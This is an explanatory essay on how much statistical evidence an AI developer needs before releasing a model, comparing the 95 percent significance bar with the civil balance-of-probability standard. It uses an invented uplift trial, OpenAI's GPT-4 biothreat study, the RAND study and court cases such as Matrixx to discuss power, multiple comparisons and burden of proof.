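# Statistical significance or balance of probability: how sure to be that an AI model is safe enough to release

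## The release decision, its two errors and the two standards

In a pre-release safety evaluation, a developer tests an AI model to judge whether it could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. The results are seldom conclusive, because the tests cover only a sample of what the model can do, involve a limited number of people or questions, and often use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Whoever decides whether to release the model must therefore also decide how strong the evidence has to be.

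Under the 95 percent bar that scientists usually use, a result is "statistically significant" when data at least that extreme would occur at most 5 percent of the time if there were no effect. Civil courts use the balance of probability, accepting a claim when it is more likely true than false. A strict standard protects only against wrongly accepting the claim that has to meet it. So although 95 percent sounds stricter than just over 50 percent, whether it is safer depends on whether the claim to be proved is "the model is dangerous" or "the model is safe enough". If a developer will hold a model back only when tests show at the 95 percent bar that it is dangerous, small or poorly designed tests will rarely meet that bar, and nearly every model will be released. If the developer will instead release a model only when tests show at the same bar that it is safe enough, the same tests will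 keep nearly every model from release.

### What the tests produce, and what a developer can do next

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, which accompany a model and describe its testing and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists automated evaluations, red teaming by outside experts, uplift trials and third-party assessments.

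An automated evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of scored tasks. On two long tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In red teaming, people try to get harmful help from a model and then judge its quality. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

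Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some researchers use the word for any gain in performance from AI, harmful or not.) An uplift trial measures this directly by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without the model and comparing the two groups' success rates. Standards of proof are easiest to compare on this kind of evidence because it gives two success rates and a difference between them.

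After testing a model, the developer can release it, release it with more safeguards, delay it, or test further. Anthropic chose the second option when it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It treated the model as if it could, and released it to the public as Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser ones.

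OpenAI used several of these options with one model, Astra. In August 2026, before the model's release, the company said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra and that it would expand testing and slow development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some frontier training after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and a longer hold on certain large training runs. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. By then it had strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions and tightened the isolation and monitoring of the model inside the company, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

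Neither company had proof of danger when it acted. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a danger wants safety shown, whereas one that waited for proof of danger could have taken the same test results as permission to go ahead. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a similar sequence for providers who sign it. Before putting a model on the market, they identify its systemic risks, analyse them and determine whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and assess again. Signatories write and justify their own criteria for "acceptable", so they still make much of the decision about how sure to be.

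### Two ways of being wrong

A model is either safe enough to release or it isn't, and the developer has to decide whether to release it based only on the test results. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The model is safe enough | The model is too dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Developer concludes "safe enough"** | Correct | False reassurance (a missed danger) |
| **Developer concludes "too dangerous"** | False alarm | Correct |

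A false alarm deprives people of a useful model and costs the developer money, but further testing can often correct it. False reassurance may be discovered only after someone has used the model to do damage. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring harmful uplift, argues for reversing the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a model that takes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm. For a given body of evidence, though, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common, so reducing both requires more or better evidence.

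The textbook names for the two errors are false positive and false negative, or type I and type II error. These names are confusing here because their meaning depends on which claim is being tested. A false positive is a false alarm in a test for danger, but false reassurance in a test for safety. "False alarm" and "false reassurance" are clearer names because each means the same thing in both tests.

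Many evaluations end in "we can't tell", but the table has no cell for that result. *Three-Decision Methods* (Rice and Krakauer, 2023) reviews a way of reading statistical tests in which the analyst concludes that a quantity is above some reference value, concludes that it is below, or makes no decision. This is a good description of what a scientist can honestly conclude from thin data. But while the analyst reserves judgement, the model is still either available to the public or not, depending on the developer's default.

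### The statistical vocabulary

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that researchers reject only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. In an uplift trial, it is usually that the model makes no difference to how many people succeed. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. The *significance level* is the cut-off for the p-value, fixed in advance. A researcher who sets it at 5 percent is using the 95 percent bar.

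*How to Use and Report on p-values* gives an example where one training method beats another by 5 points on a 100-point scale, with a p-value of 0.04. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would turn up about 4 percent of the time. The guide then makes a very common mistake by restating the 4 percent as the probability that the difference was "just due to chance". The calculation assumes that chance alone caused the difference, so it can't measure how probable that assumption is.

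To work out how likely a model is to be dangerous, a developer needs a *prior probability*, which is how likely the claim seemed before the new evidence, and a *posterior probability*, which is how likely it is once the evidence has been added. Two people who accept the same data can reach different posteriors because they started from different priors. Because a p-value involves no prior, it is easier to agree on, but a developer can't work out the posterior from it alone.

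A p-value above the cut-off doesn't establish the null hypothesis either. *Evidentiary standards*, a teaching page on p-values, compares such a result to a failed prosecution, where the court could not detect guilt but the defendant may still have committed the crime. Confidence intervals and power help show how informative such a result is. A *95 percent confidence interval* is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. Rice and Krakauer describe it more exactly as all the null values that a test at the 5 percent level would not reject. If a wide interval includes both zero and a dangerous rise, the data rule out neither. *Power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real, and one minus power is the chance of missing it.

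Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, which means missing a real effect of the stated size one time in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least 95 percent for studies of harmful uplift, calculated for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. However, after a trial run with volunteers to find problems in the protocol, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It argues instead for detailed measurements at each step of the work and observation of how people actually use the model. That is a reasonable way to learn from a laboratory, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and needs some standard for judging whether the results count for or against release.

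### Where the 5 percent came from

The 5 percent level is a convention whose best-known source is Ronald Fisher, a statistician who worked on crop experiments at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. In a 1925 handbook, Fisher observed that a result about two standard deviations from the average corresponds to odds of 1 in 20, and wrote that it is "convenient to take this point as a limit" (quoted in the short tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing*). *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* (Cowles and Davis, 1982) traces conventional cut-offs back to around 1900 and credits Fisher with the first formal statement of the 5 percent level.

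A year later Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, proposed ignoring results that failed to reach the 5 percent level. He considered a fact established only if a well-designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach that level, which implies running it more than once. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) explains why 5 percent suited this work. If someone wrongly announced that a treatment improved yields, others would try it, fail, and drop it. Missing a useful treatment was the more serious error, so Fisher wanted a fairly lenient test for deciding which results deserved further study.

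Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced the two types of error and the idea of power a few years later, never recommended a fixed threshold. They held that the choice of error rates "must be left to the investigator" (Amrhein and colleagues, 2017, *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*). The 5 percent level became standard anyway. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, repeats the statistician George Cobb's explanation that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and scientists use it because they were taught it in college.

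None of this history involves dangerous products. If one trial missed a useful treatment, Fisher's colleagues could sow another field the following year and still find it. A developer who overlooks a danger in an AI model, however, goes on to release the model.

### More likely than not

The other standard comes from civil courts, where American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. English courts apply it even in serious child protection cases. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a judge deciding whether someone has harmed a child must apply the "simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less". Neither the gravity of the accusation nor the gravity of the consequences raises the standard. The judge may take into account how common or rare such events are, much as a statistician would use a prior.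 In *S-B (Children)* (2009), a trial judge had thought it 60 percent likely that the father, and not the mother, had injured a baby. That was enough to identify him as responsible, but the judge had not done so, and the UK Supreme Court therefore sent the case back for rehearing.

*In re B* also shows that the outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof. A girl of 16 had accused her stepfather of abuse. The judge could not find it more likely than not that the girl was telling the truth, or that the stepfather was. The accusation failed because the burden of proof lay on those who made it. If the law had required the stepfather to show that nothing had happened, he would have lost on the same evidence and by the same standard.

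The courts apply this test to what has already happened, but they treat predictions differently, as Lady Hale explains in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013). A court may protect a child who is "likely" to suffer harm, where "likely" means only a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the harm. The prediction must still rest on facts proved on the balance of probability. A release decision involves both a question of present fact, whether the model makes people better at a dangerous task, and a prediction, whether someone will use it to hurt others. A developer that invokes "the civil standard" for the whole decision leaves out the courts' separate test for predictions.

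### An invented trial

Suppose a developer recruits 100 people with no special training and sets them a risky task. It randomly assigns 50 to work without the model and 50 to work with it. Ten people (20 percent) complete the task without the model and 15 (30 percent) do so with it, so the success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the model.

Before the trial, the developer said that a rise of 15 percentage points would matter. This figure is the margin, the smallest added danger that would change the release decision. The developer has to set it before seeing the results, because afterwards it could easily pick a figure that the model happens to satisfy.

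The observed rise is smaller than the margin, but the groups are so small that the true rise might be 3 points or 20. Three more successes among the people with the model would have pushed the observed rise past 15 points, and five fewer would have eliminated it. The result falls well short of the 95 percent standard for rejecting the claim that the model makes no difference, but someone who started with no view either way should now think some rise is more likely than none.

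Should the developer release the model?

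## Testing against "no added danger" at the 95 percent level

Most researchers would start with the null hypothesis that the model makes no difference to how many people succeed, then ask whether the trial's results are surprising enough to reject it. The calculation has four steps.

1. If the model makes no difference, the two groups are really one group of 100 people, of whom 25 succeeded. The best estimate of anyone's chance of success is therefore 25 percent.
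2. Two groups of 50 such people will still differ by luck. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/50), or about 8.7 percentage points.
3. The observed rise of 10 points is 1.15 standard errors above zero.
4. On a bell curve, luck alone produces a rise at least that large about 12 percent of the time, so the p-value is 0.12.

This p-value is one-sided because only an improvement in people's performance at a dangerous task would be a reason to hold the model back. A two-sided test would double it to about 0.25. Both values are above 0.05, so the result is "not significant" either way. A developer that holds a model back only on significant evidence of danger would release this one.

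With ten successes in the group without the model, the result would have been significant only if the group with it had at least 18, a rise of 16 points. The developer had decided that a rise of 15 points would matter, but under this rule it would have held the model back only after seeing a larger rise than that, and would have released it after a rise of 14 points.

### What the 5 percent limits

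The 5 percent limits false alarms. If the model makes no difference, a developer that treats every significant result as a sign of danger will be wrong about one time in twenty, whether it recruits 50 people or 5,000. The 5 percent doesn't limit how often the trial would miss a real danger. To find that out, someone has to choose a size of danger and calculate the trial's power to detect it.

Suppose the model truly raises the share of people who succeed by 15 points, from 20 percent to 35 percent. If the developer ran the trial many times, the observed rise would vary around 15 points. It has to exceed about 14.7 points to be significant at the 5 percent level, so it would fall short almost half the time. At the 0.5 percent level it has to exceed about 23 points, and it would fall short about four times in five.

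These chances depend heavily on how many people take part:

| People in each group | Chance of missing a true 15-point rise, 5 percent level | Chance of missing it, 0.5 percent level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 68% | 92% |
| 50 | 49% | 82% |
| 100 | 23% | 58% |
| 200 | 4% | 21% |

The false alarm rate is the same within each column. So two developers can both report that they "tested at the 95 percent level" even if one would miss a 15-point rise two times in three and the other would miss it one time in twenty-five. Readers can't tell these tests apart unless the developers also report their power. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95 percent power, which would take about 190 people in each group at the 5 percent level and about 310 at the 0.5 percent level.

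This also gives a developer a bad incentive. In ordinary research, a scientist who runs too small a study will probably have nothing to publish. But a developer that needs only a non-significant result to release its model improves its chances by recruiting fewer people. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out the same problem in projects that repeat earlier experiments. Some of these projects counted a repeat as a success if both it and the original were non-significant, and researchers can virtually always achieve that kind of success with a small enough sample.

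### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Doctors have made this mistake for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a medical trial "negative" when it had found no significant difference between treatments. They wrote that such a trial has usually shown only "an absence of evidence of a difference".

One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. That gave them a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. A test at the 5 percent level has about the same chance when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly distinguish the two cases. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included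 differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but when researchers combined all 24, they found that the drugs cut mortality by 22 percent. Doctors had been slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the trials seemed to show no effect. A developer that tests one model after another in small trials could likewise get a series of non-significant results even if every model added some danger.

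Altman and Bland thought it was usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They were much less comfortable applying that rule to possible hazards, such as pesticide residues in drinking water, where "no evidence of harm" becomes a reason to do nothing. They advised readers to look for an estimate of the effect and its confidence interval, not just a p-value. In the invented trial, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 27. That result is compatible with a harmless model and with one whose added danger far exceeds the margin.

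The mistake is still common. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 63 interpretations of non-significant results in paper abstracts and classified 18 as claims that there was no effect. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues for keeping significance tests, but it also calls inferring no effect from a non-significant result a well-known fallacy and recommends paying attention to the chance of missing a real effect. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a reader of a safety evaluation if the developer never calculated that chance.

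In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American research institute RAND, 12 teams of three planned a biological attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models available in the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan's viability from 1 to 9. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, and the teams with a model averaged 0.22 points lower, with a p-value of 0.64. The paper reports that the test could detect only differences of about one point or more. Its published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher for the teams with a model.

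Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but in the same report they concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities. The significance test gave no support for that conclusion, but the teams' chat logs gave some, because one model refused many detailed questions and neither offered important information that was missing from the internet. The conclusion applied to the models of 2023. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

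### Testing for many dangers at once

The invented trial measured one outcome, but real evaluations usually measure several, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level and the model affects none of them, the chance that at least one result is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each has to reach the 0.5 percent level, and the chance of any false alarm is then no more than 5 percent. The correction also makes real increases in danger harder to detect, as the right-hand column of the table above shows. If the developer in the invented trial had measured ten outcomes, it would have needed 23 successes with the model instead of 18, and it would have missed a true 15-point rise in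 any one outcome about 82 percent of the time. A developer that tests for more dangers is less likely to detect each one, unless it also recruits more people.

There is still a good case for some correction. A developer that tested every model on ten outcomes without correcting would raise an alarm about roughly four in ten of its harmless models. It would delay useful products and add safeguards that get in the way of legitimate biologists. Its staff would probably also learn to ignore alarms, which would be dangerous when one was real. Analysts who can look through many outcomes after the fact will nearly always find one that seems alarming, and often a plausible explanation for it.

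Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true rise in the invented trial were 5 points, the observed rise would have to reach about 15 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the danger about threefold.

Whether a developer should correct for multiple comparisons depends on what it wants to know. If it wants to know which of ten abilities the model improves, it is testing ten claims and should correct for the chance of finding an improvement by luck. If it wants to know whether the model helps people with the task as a whole, it can run one test on a total score chosen beforehand, which needs no correction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming a single primary outcome before the experiment begins, partly because researchers are otherwise tempted to try several and report selectively. Naming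 one outcome also guards against a developer that hopes to find nothing, which could otherwise split one question into many and correct for all of them, making a real effect harder to detect.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The most public argument over such a correction concerned GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model in January 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions.

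Each participant worked through five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing which had involved the model. On average, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. The researchers found no improvement in innovation, time taken or how difficult the participants found the tasks.

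OpenAI ran a separate one-sided test for every measure, task and group, and applied a Bonferroni correction. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make fifty tests, and correcting for all of them would lower the cut-off from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. With only 25 people on each side of a comparison, a test that strict has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it exceeds one standard deviation, which is very large for most studies of people. None of the differences was significant. OpenAI added in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference would have been significant.

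Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the correction inappropriate. He argued that it suits "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher with no clear hypothesis tries many correlations and reports the one that worked. OpenAI had an obvious question in advance, whether the model makes people more accurate. Marcus thought the company had probably made the mistake by accident, and recommended repeating the study with more experts and a single test registered beforehand. He also objected that OpenAI could not have proved the null hypothesis even if its correction had been right.

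Walsh (2024), reviewing the OpenAI and RAND studies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the correction as the main objection to OpenAI's analysis and added that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. The scoring may also have hidden useful information, because participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps they got right.

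Marcus was right on the main point, that a study meant to find out whether a model helps people should test exactly that, and the improvement in total accuracy was significant at the usual level. His objection is weaker because OpenAI reported five measures and doesn't seem to have named total accuracy as the deciding one beforehand. Picking it afterwards because it was significant would be the kind of selection that corrections for multiple comparisons exist to prevent. OpenAI could have settled the matter by naming the deciding measure in the study plan.

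Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which happens one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the more capable experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would have done better throughout. He also noted that on the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with the model reached a high score, against one of the 25 without it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, puts the chance of a split at least that favourable to the model at about 17 percent if the model made no difference. Marcus had also picked this task out of several, and the chance of finding such a split in at least one of them is higher. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, as he suggested, but poor evidence that GPT-4 quadruples an expert's chance of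 a high score.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly, but it had already conceded much of the argument in its paper. It warned that its significance tests "were designed to minimize false positives, not false negatives", and that false negatives may be much worse when evaluating risk. It also admitted that the trial could detect only very large effects, and that nobody yet knew how big an increase in access to information would be dangerous, so the study had no margin to compare its results with. Although the results were not statistically significant, OpenAI took them to indicate that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats.

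OpenAI's headline finding was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". The "at most" is doubtful because the 0.88 points were an estimate from a small sample, and the true figure could have been higher as easily as lower. To justify "at most", the company would have needed to give the upper end of a confidence interval and explain why an uplift of that size would still be mild.

Much of the press coverage was more reassuring than the study. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said the model posed "negligible additional risk" and was no riskier than searching online. Bloomberg reported "at most" a slight risk, though its article, reprinted by The Edge Singapore, also included OpenAI's caveat that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. Semafor's Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called it "good news, sort of", and Gizmodo summed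 up the company's message as "you're fine… probably!" At least one report, as excerpted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, mentioned the footnote's finding that GPT-4 had given all participants a "statistically significant" advantage in total accuracy, but omitted that this held only without the correction. Depending on which report they read, readers could conclude that the study had found a significant effect or hardly any effect.

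### A stricter bar for new claims

Some researchers want a stricter cut-off even for a single outcome. The guidelines for randomized trials in AI evaluation, published in May 2026, set it at 0.005 for "novel AI causal claims". This is the same 0.5 percent that the Bonferroni correction gives for ten outcomes, but here the reasons are that the field is young, its researchers have many choices in how they analyse their data, and false positives in early studies could set bad precedents. The number comes from a 2018 proposal to tighten the standard for discoveries across many sciences.

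A stricter cut-off requires more participants. *Let's Set Half a Percent as the Standard for Statistical Significance*, a blog post in favour of the change, quotes the original proposal's estimate that moving from 5 percent to 0.5 percent while keeping 80 percent power requires samples about 70 percent larger. In return, false positive rates would typically fall by more than half, and scientists would waste less money following up false leads. The invented trial, which uses a one-sided test, would need about 205 people in each group instead of about 110. If the developer kept its 50 people and adopted the new cut-off, it would get fewer false alarms but would miss a 15-point rise four times in five. If it also measured ten outcomes and corrected for them, the cut-off would fall to 0.05 percent and it would miss that rise 95 percent of the time.

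The guidelines don't recommend that. They tell researchers to calculate the sample size for the stricter level, to treat p-values as a matter of degree instead of pass or fail, and to call weaker results "suggestive" instead of "non-significant". They allow looser cut-offs for direct replications and for trials with more than 1,000 people per group that registered their plans in advance. When researchers expect little or no effect, the guidelines also suggest equivalence testing, which looks for positive evidence that an effect is small.

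The claim that a new model adds danger is both novel and causal. If a research group wants to publish it as an established finding that legislators and other laboratories will rely on, a significance threshold of 0.005 is sensible, because a false report that a certain kind of model helps people make weapons could shape policy for years.

A release decision is different, partly because a developer whose result misses 0.005 may release the model, whereas a scientist would run another study. The original argument for the stricter level also concerned discoveries that were unlikely to begin with, where most "significant" results would be flukes. But a capable general-purpose model could plausibly help people with a technical task. Developers run uplift trials because they think it might, and the biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 typically judged that it would save an expert meaningful time.

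"This model adds no danger" is also a causal claim about a new system, and people rely on it as soon as the model is public. A developer that demands a p-value below 0.005 before it accepts that the model adds danger, and otherwise accepts that it adds none, holds the two claims to very different standards. The guidelines themselves set a more cautious standard for harm to the people in a trial. Under them, researchers should report every harm in each group, "not only statistically significant ones".

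## Deciding on the balance of probability

The balance of probability holds "this model is too dangerous" and "this model is safe enough" to the same standard. A developer accepts whichever claim has a posterior probability above one half. To work that out, it starts from how likely the claim seemed before the test and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another:

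posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a result is three times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Someone who began at even odds that the model is dangerous now has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent probability, and would hold the model back. Someone who began at 1 to 9 now has odds of 3 to 9, or 25 percent, and would release it.

The main argument for a threshold of one half is that it leads to the fewest mistakes. Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, a law review article on statistical proof, explains that civil courts regard a wrong verdict for the plaintiff as just as bad as one for the defendant. The courts should therefore make as few mistakes as possible by always siding with the more probable claim. If one mistake does more damage than the other, the same reasoning leads to a different threshold.

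This standard also allows evidence that doesn't fit a significance test. The three chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 had no comparison group and no obvious null hypothesis, but someone estimating how likely the model is to help a weapon-maker can still use them.

### The invented trial

In the invented trial, 10 of 50 people succeeded without the model and 15 of 50 with it. The developer could start from a *flat prior*, which here means that before the trial it treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely in each group. The calculation then has four steps.

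1. With a flat prior, the estimated success rate is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of people plus two. That gives 11/52, or 21.2 percent, without the model and 16/52, or 30.8 percent, with it.
2. The estimated rise is the difference, 9.6 percentage points.
3. The standard deviation of that estimate is about 8.5 points.
4. Zero is 1.14 standard deviations below the estimate, so the probability that the model adds some danger is about 87 percent. The 15-point margin is 0.64 standard deviations above it, so the probability that the rise exceeds the margin is about 26 percent.

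The model probably adds some danger, but there is a 74 percent probability that the rise in people's performance doesn't exceed the 15-point margin. A developer would therefore hold the model back if it asked whether the model makes people any better at the task, but release it if it asked whether the rise exceeds the margin. The second question fits this trial better because the developer set the margin beforehand, though a developer that hasn't set one can only ask the first.

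With flat priors, "probably some added danger" just means that more people succeeded with the model than without it. Eleven successes against ten would be enough. This is the same as a one-sided significance test at the 50 percent level instead of the 5 percent level, and its error rates are very different:

| Rule for holding the model back | Successes needed with the model | Harmless models held back | True 15-point rises missed |
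| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant at the 5 percent level | 18 | about 5% | about 49% |
| Probably some added danger | 11 | about 50% | about 4% |
| Probably more than 15 points | 18 | about 5% | about 50% |

"Probably some added danger" is a very sensitive rule. The developer would need 200 people in each group to miss as few 15-point rises with a test at the 5 percent level. But the rule would also hold back half of all harmless models, however many people the developer recruited, because people given a model that makes no difference are as likely to finish slightly ahead of the other group as slightly behind.

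The first and third rules need the same 18 successes only because of the size of this trial. With 200 people in each group, a rise of about 7 points would be significant, but a developer that asked about the margin would still need a rise of about 15 points. It would also keep missing about half of the models whose true rise is exactly 15 points, although a larger trial would help it catch models well above the margin.

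### Why 95 percent confidence is not a 95 percent burden of proof

The 87 percent is close to one minus the one-sided p-value of 0.12. The two usually agree in simple comparisons with flat priors, which makes it easy to forget the prior and mistake any p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true.

A woman suing the drug company Wyeth admitted that a p-value of 0.15 was three times the usual cut-off, but argued that it "represents 85% certainty", more than enough for a civil court. Kaye and Stern (2025) give her argument as an example of a common mistake. Their *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* is a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that American judges use.

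Two economists made the same mistake when they claimed, in a brief to the US Supreme Court, that a p-value of 9 percent gives odds of about 10 to 1 that an effect is real. Kaye refuted this in Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011) with a bag of 100 coins. One coin has tails on both sides, and each of the other 99 has a 30 percent chance of landing tails. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it twice and gets two tails. Any one of the 99 has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, chance of doing this, so the p-value is 0.09. But because those 99 make up nearly the whole bag, the odds are still about 9 to 1 that the drawn coin is one of them.

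In 1985, the law professor Neil Cohen proposed that a plaintiff should win only if the whole confidence interval around the probability that their claim is true lies above one half. He worried that two probabilities can be equal even when one rests on much better evidence. Six heads in ten tosses and 600,000 heads in a million both suggest that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but only the second result is trustworthy.

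Kaye objected that a confidence interval doesn't measure how sure anyone should be. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. But the probability that a particular interval contains it also depends on what was known beforehand, so it may not be 95 percent.

To show that this can change a verdict, Kaye imagined a batch of computer chips that came from one of two machines. Half the chips from the worse machine work, compared with 60 percent from the better one. The worse machine makes twice as many batches. Someone tests 100 chips and has to decide which machine made them.

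| Rule | Working chips needed to conclude "better machine" | Wrong if the worse machine made them | Wrong if the better machine made them | Wrong overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 percent bar | 58 | 5% | 34% | 15% |
| Equal error rates | 55 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| More likely than not | 57 | 8% | 27% | 14% |

Cohen preferred the rule with equal error rates because he thought it treated plaintiffs and defendants equally. Kaye replied that if the two mistakes are equally bad, a court should minimise the total number of mistakes, which "more likely than not" does. Here that rule reduces the total only slightly, but it also has the advantage of accounting for how many batches each machine makes. If the better machine made twice as many, the cut-off would drop from 57 chips to 54. The cut-offs under the other two rules would not change.

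A developer that demands 95 percent confidence before it holds a model back is therefore not asking to be 95 percent sure of danger.

Even reference works get confidence intervals wrong. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman praises Kaye and Stern's chapter, but in *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* he finds wrong definitions in three other chapters of the same manual.

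### Safety signals that are not significant

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company could keep quiet about possible harm because the evidence wasn't statistically significant. Investors alleged that Matrixx knew of at least 12 people who had lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam. The company had assured the public that trials showed "no statistically significant difference" in side effects between the remedy and a placebo. Years later, after more than 130 reports, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the company to take corrective action.

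Matrixx wanted a rule that such reports don't matter to investors unless there are enough of them to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Justice Sotomayor reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence of causation that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors sometimes would too, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

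Kaye agreed with the result but pointed out a practical problem with Matrixx's rule. To calculate a p-value for 12 reports, someone has to decide how many to expect if the remedy is harmless. That number depends on whether they compare its users with everyone, with people who have colds, or with people who use other nasal sprays. Kaye warned in Bloomberg Law that such a rule would encourage "strategic behavior by inventive statisticians". A developer that receives scattered reports of people misusing its model has the same problem, because it doesn't know how many people would have managed to do the same things without the model.

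The case was about whether investors would have wanted to know about the reports, not how much evidence proves that a product is harmful, and the Court said it was not attempting to define reliable evidence of causation. It also required more than the mere existence of reports. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs* explains that the reports' source, content and context could meet this requirement. In this case, three medical professionals had reported more than ten patients with a serious condition. Schachtman (2015), in *Zoloft MDL Relieves Matrixx Depression*, complains that several lower courts nevertheless treated the Court's passing remarks about significance as its ruling. Kaye and Stern add that results with very large p-values are too unreliable for a court even to admit as proof.

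*Matrixx* is therefore a good precedent for disclosure. By the same reasoning, OpenAI was right to publish the 0.88-point rise in experts' accuracy with GPT-4, even though the rise was not statistically significant after correction. But evidence can be worth reporting even when it doesn't show that danger is more likely than not.

### Is the scientific bar too high for protective decisions?

Carl Cranor, a philosopher who published a book on regulating toxic substances in 1993, is one of several writers who think scientists' usual standard is wrong for protecting people. They argue that scientists are so anxious to avoid reporting false effects that they miss too many real ones.

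Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, made a similar argument about climate change in the New York Times in January 2015. She wrote that the 95 percent standard places the burden of proof on victims instead of, for example, the manufacturer of a harmful product. She thought scientists could reasonably accept weaker statistical evidence when they already had other reasons to expect harm. Her example was second-hand smoke, which exposes bystanders to the same carcinogens that smokers inhale. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepted a 90 percent standard for second-hand smoke instead of 95.

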